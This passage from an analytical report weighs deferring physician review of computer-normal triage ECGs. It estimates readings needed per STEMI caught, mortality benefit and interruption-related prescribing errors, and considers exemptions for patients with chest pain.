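The two figures differ by a factor of 19, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If only one reading in 6,600 led to a change, fewer than one in 1,000 studies the size of the Montreal one would find three or more changes.

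The figures differ partly because they count different things. The 6,600 figure counts only STEMIs that a physician recognised immediately from the ECG. The three changes near Montreal include a transfer to the resuscitation area and the 68-year-old woman's catheterisation, which followed a positive troponin test. Without her catheterisation, the figure is one change per 530 readings. If only the remaining emergency catheterisation counts, it is one per 1,051, or nearly nine hours.

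The other important assumption is the number of heart attacks below STEMI thresholds. The table includes these heart attacks and shows how long a department with 6.6 computer-normal triage ECGs a day, as in Massachusetts, would take to reach each number of readings.

| Assumptions | Readings per patient | Physician time at 30 seconds each | Time for the department to reach this number |
|---|---|---|---|
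| STEMI only, a third recognised | 6,600 | 55 hours | 2.7 years |
| STEMI only, all recognised | 2,200 | 18 hours | 11 months |
| STEMI and 85 subtle occlusions per 10,000 triage ECGs, 4.1% of both labelled normal, a third recognised | 2,400 | 20 hours | 1 year |
| STEMI and 150 subtle occlusions per 10,000, 12.5% of the subtle ones labelled normal, a third recognised | 650 | 5 hours | 3 months |
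| Any relevant change in management, as near Montreal | 350 | 3 hours | 8 weeks |

The fourth row is close to the Montreal figure, but it assumes more missed occlusions than is plausible given the Massachusetts cohort. It also assumes that physicians recognise a third of the subtle occlusions, which may be too high. For a department like the one in Massachusetts, a figure in the low thousands seems more plausible than one in the hundreds.

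The benefit to each patient is also uncertain. The mortality ranges that Smith, Meyers and colleagues cite for prompt and late treatment differ by about 3 percentage points at the lower end and 10 at the upper end. If delay caused the whole difference, prompt treatment would save one life for every 10 to 35 patients. At 6,600 readings per patient, that is 66,000 to 230,000 readings for each life saved, but at 350 it is 3,500 to 12,000. Early treatment also spares heart muscle in patients who would have survived anyway.

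The harm from the interruptions is even harder to estimate. The Sydney figures gave an upper limit of about one extra prescribing error a day across the department. Over the 1,000 days it takes to make 6,600 readings, physicians would make up to 1,000 extra errors, most of them minor, for each STEMI they caught. If the true rate is a hundredth of the upper limit, they would make ten. With the Montreal figure, the range is from less than one error per STEMI caught to about 50.

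On these estimates, deferral looks more attractive the rarer missed heart attacks are and the more often interruptions cause errors. Immediate review would be hard to defend at 6,600 readings and 1,000 errors, but stopping it would be hard to justify at 350 readings and less than one error.

### Deferral only for patients without chest pain

A department could keep immediate review for patients with chest pain and defer it for the rest. This would meet one of the critics' main demands, since Grauer insists on interrupting physicians for patients with new or recent chest pain. It would also have covered the 68-year-old woman near Montreal, whose chest pain the researchers called atypical, and the 30-year-old man with the blocked circumflex artery.

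How much safer the exemption makes deferral depends on how many of the missed heart attacks occur in patients without chest pain. These patients account for 42% of the computer-normal ECGs, if the proportion in Massachusetts is typical. If they also account for 42% of the missed heart attacks, an immediate reading is equally useful in both groups, and the exemption only reduces the number of deferred readings. The table is based on the estimate of one STEMI caught per 6,600 readings and assumes physicians recognise a third of the missed STEMIs in each group.

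| Share of missed STEMIs in patients without chest pain | Readings per STEMI caught, without chest pain | Readings per STEMI caught, with chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27,700 | 4,300 |
| 20% | 13,900 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 5,500 | 7,700 |

If the share is 20%, physicians would need 116 hours of immediate review of tracings from patients without chest pain to catch one STEMI. The Massachusetts department records only about 2.8 such tracings a day, so catching one there would take nearly 14 years. Deferring these readings would then be easy to defend, at least for STEMI.

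If the share without chest pain were 50%, the exemption would protect the wrong group. GE Healthcare's estimate that half of STEMI patients have no typical episode of severe chest pain is weak support for that figure, because many of those patients probably have milder or unusual chest pain and would still qualify for immediate review. Most of the published cases of falsely normal ECGs described here involved chest pain, which suggests a lower share, but physicians are more likely to suspect a heart attack in patients with chest pain and publish the case. None of the cohort studies reported the share directly.

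The exemption would also leave physicians with most of the interruptions, because fewer than half as many readings could wait. And it would not protect patients whose ECG shows a different danger. DiFabio and Patel, who reviewed the study by Deutsch and colleagues for the emergency medicine site JournalFeed, found its results promising but did not expect to change their practice, partly because the study did not screen for problems such as electrolyte disturbances. A patient with high potassium may have weakness but no chest pain, and the ECG would then wait for review.

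Their review also raises the possibility of limiting deferral to low-risk patients, such as those under 35. Heart attacks are rare at that age, but the man with the blocked circumflex artery was 30, so an age limit could not safely replace the exemption for chest pain.
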